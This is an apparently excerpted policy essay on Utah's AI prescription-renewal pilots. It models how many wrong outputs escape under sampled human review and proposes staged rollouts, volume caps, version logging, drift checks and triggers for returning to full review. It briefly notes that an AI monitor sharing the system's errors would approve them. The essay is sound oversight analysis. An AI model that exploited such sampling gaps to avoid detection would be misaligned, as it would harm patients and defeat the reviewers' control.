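In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state declined. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This was a good answer about the first phase, but most of the criticism was about whether the later phases would be safe, and the response did not settle that. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public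 Citizen, objects to a design in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The state has since tightened the terms. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions of any kind. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the office must still approve the move. If an uncommon group such as blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, it could have reached the second phase under the old rule after about five reviewed prescriptions. Even if all five were correct, they would rule out only error rates above 45%, while 250 correct prescriptions in the group would rule out error rates above 1.2%. The state also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a drug for headaches, from the list.

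In the two newest pilots, August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that clinicians will check the outputs of both at first. According to HealthDay, both companies need written approval to reduce that oversight, so completing a set number of reviews is not enough.

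### What a new fault costs under sampling

Suppose a process has passed all its early checks, and reviewers now look at a random fraction f of its outputs. Then an update introduces a fault. Each wrong output has a probability f of landing in the sample, so the chance that the first k wrong outputs all escape is (1 − f)^k. The average number of wrong outputs, up to and including the first one sampled, is

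$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-f)^k=\frac{1}{f}$$

With f = 1%, the process produces an average of 100 wrong outputs by the time one reaches a reviewer, and the other 99 have gone out unseen. The total has a 5% chance of exceeding 298. If the reviewer recognises only half of the wrong outputs they see, the average number produced by the time one is recognised doubles to 200.

The share of cases with the trigger doesn't appear in the formula. A rare trigger delays detection, but it slows the production of wrong outputs by the same factor. What does depend on the trigger's frequency is the number of wrong outputs released while the sampled case waits for review and the operator prepares to stop the process. If the process makes w wrong decisions a day and T days pass between sampling the first one and stopping the process, the expected total is

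$$\text{wrong outputs}\approx\frac{1}{f}+wT$$

The following figures are for a process that makes 10,000 decisions a day, with f = 1% and T = 14 days.

| Share of cases with the trigger | Average days until one is sampled | Wrong decisions by then | Further wrong decisions in the next 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 100 | 7,000 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 100 | 700 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 14 |

For common faults, reviewing cases quickly matters far more than reviewing a large sample. When the trigger occurs in 0.5% of cases, doubling the sample from 1% to 2% would double the reviewers' work and avoid about 50 wrong decisions. Cutting the delay from 14 days to one would avoid 650 without adding checks. Sample size matters more for the rarest trigger in the table, but doubling it still only reduces the total from 114 wrong decisions to 64.

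In Nolla's final stage, 10% of prescriptions are sampled, so the first wrong prescription to be sampled is, on average, the tenth. Monthly review adds a further delay. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a new fault affects 2% of them, 20 patients will have the wrong treatment by the end of the first month, and there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. That seems a reasonable risk for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

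The same schedule is harder to defend for some of Doctronic's medicines, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Its third phase allows a monthly sample as small as 5%, so on average there would be 20 wrong renewals by the time one is sampled. Public Citizen's objection is therefore strongest for drugs where one wrong renewal could do serious harm. Because each group of medicines now advances separately, the state could keep checking every renewal of those drugs while it samples the rest.

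### Limiting the damage in advance

#### Releasing to a few users first

Sending a new version to fewer users lets reviewers check a larger fraction f of its outputs, which lowers the average of 1/f wrong outputs before detection. If f stays the same, the wrong outputs only arrive more slowly. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a day and can check 100 of them. It can use the new version for every claim and check 1% of the decisions, or it can give the new version 1% of the claims, leave the rest with the old one, and check all 100 new decisions. If 0.5% of claims trigger a fault in the new version, both methods take two days on average to find it, but the first produces 100 wrong decisions in that time and the second produces one. If two more weeks pass before someone stops the new version, the first method adds 700 wrong decisions and the second adds seven.

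Starting with full inspection and then reducing it works only if the first users resemble the later ones. The office should therefore choose the first claims at random, unless it adds more from groups where it suspects errors. If it starts with one convenient district, those claims might not include any that trigger the error.

#### Capping volume between reviews

An operator can also use the clean record to decide how much to release next. After n checked cases without an error, the error rate could still be about 3/n. If the operator releases M more outputs before the next review, up to 3M/n of them could be wrong on average. To keep that number below K, the cap is

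$$M\leq\frac{Kn}{3}$$

After 300 correct cases, an office willing to risk ten wrong decisions can release 1,000 more before it pauses for review. If reviewers check all 1,000 and find no errors, the next cap is about 4,300. If they check only 100 and find no errors, the total of correct cases rises to 400 and the next cap is about 1,300. The software can stop automatically at the cap, so that unnoticed errors cannot keep accumulating when reviews fall behind.

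The cap grows with every clean case only while the version and the inputs stay the same.

#### Recording versions and restarting after changes

The software should record which versions of the model, its instructions and its reference documents produced each output. Reviewers can then tell which clean cases still count as evidence, and when they find a fault, they can search for the outputs from the versions that had it. Doctronic's agreement already requires a log of every decision point, so adding version numbers would be a small change.

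That agreement also provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters, and for using clinical outcomes in the AI's training, but it has no rule for returning to full review after such an update. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to a tool and those changes would get less scrutiny than the original did, TechTarget reports. Checking again after each update needn't take much work. An office with 10,000 decisions a month and a monthly update could check the first 300 after each change, or 3% of the total. If it found no errors, that would rule out an error rate above 1%, but not a rare fault, so the office should also rerun difficult test cases from earlier versions.

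Utah does require one kind of return to full inspection. If Nolla's system has a critical failure or causes a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians must go back to approving every prescription. This is a weaker trigger than Dodge's, since many wrong prescriptions cause no severe harm. When a physician merely disagrees with a prescription, the published terms require a full review of that case, and not of everything the system issues. For a process that makes systematic errors, it would be safer to return to full inspection after

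- any change to the model, its instructions, its reference documents or its tools;
- a wrong output that recurs when someone reruns the case, until the cause is known;
- a clear change in the kinds of case that arrive;
- a missed review deadline.

An isolated random error doesn't justify returning to full inspection. If the error rate is known and acceptable, inspecting everything again after each error would use up the savings from automation and reveal little.

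#### Watching for drift

An office can spot some warning signs without knowing which decisions were correct. It can count how many claims have foreign income, a recent move or any other recorded feature, and compare the counts with those from the period of full inspection. If 1% of claims used to include foreign income, a month with 10,000 claims should have about 100 that do, give or take 20. If there are 200, the work has clearly changed, even if every sampled decision was correct.

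Doctronic's referral rate could serve the same purpose. If the system normally refers 28% of requests to a physician, the share in 1,000 requests should almost always fall between 24% and 32%. A drop to 20% might mean patients have become simpler to treat, or an update has disabled a safety rule. Either way, a physician should review the cases before more renewals go out. Utah's pilots report such figures to the state monthly, but the companies could compute them daily.

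Under Doctronic's agreement, a language model also reviews every patient interaction. This covers the 90% or more of renewals outside the physicians' sample, but if the model makes the same mistakes as the system, it will approve them. Physicians should therefore draw part of their sample from interactions the model has approved.

#### Keeping decisions reversible

The harm from a wrong output also depends on how long it takes someone to correct it. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If it issued only 30-day renewals in the first months after prior review ended, a patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed would get at most a month of the wrong medicine before the next assessment. However, patients would have to request renewals three times as often as with 90-day renewals.

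A benefits office could let the program approve claims immediately but hold its refusals for a weekly review. A wrongly refused claimant would then wait up to a week instead of losing the benefit. Wrong approvals are hard to reverse because people spend the money, and demanding it back can harm them, as it did the British carers who received repayment demands. The office could limit that harm by capping the amount the program may award without review and by promising not to reclaim money it paid through its own error.
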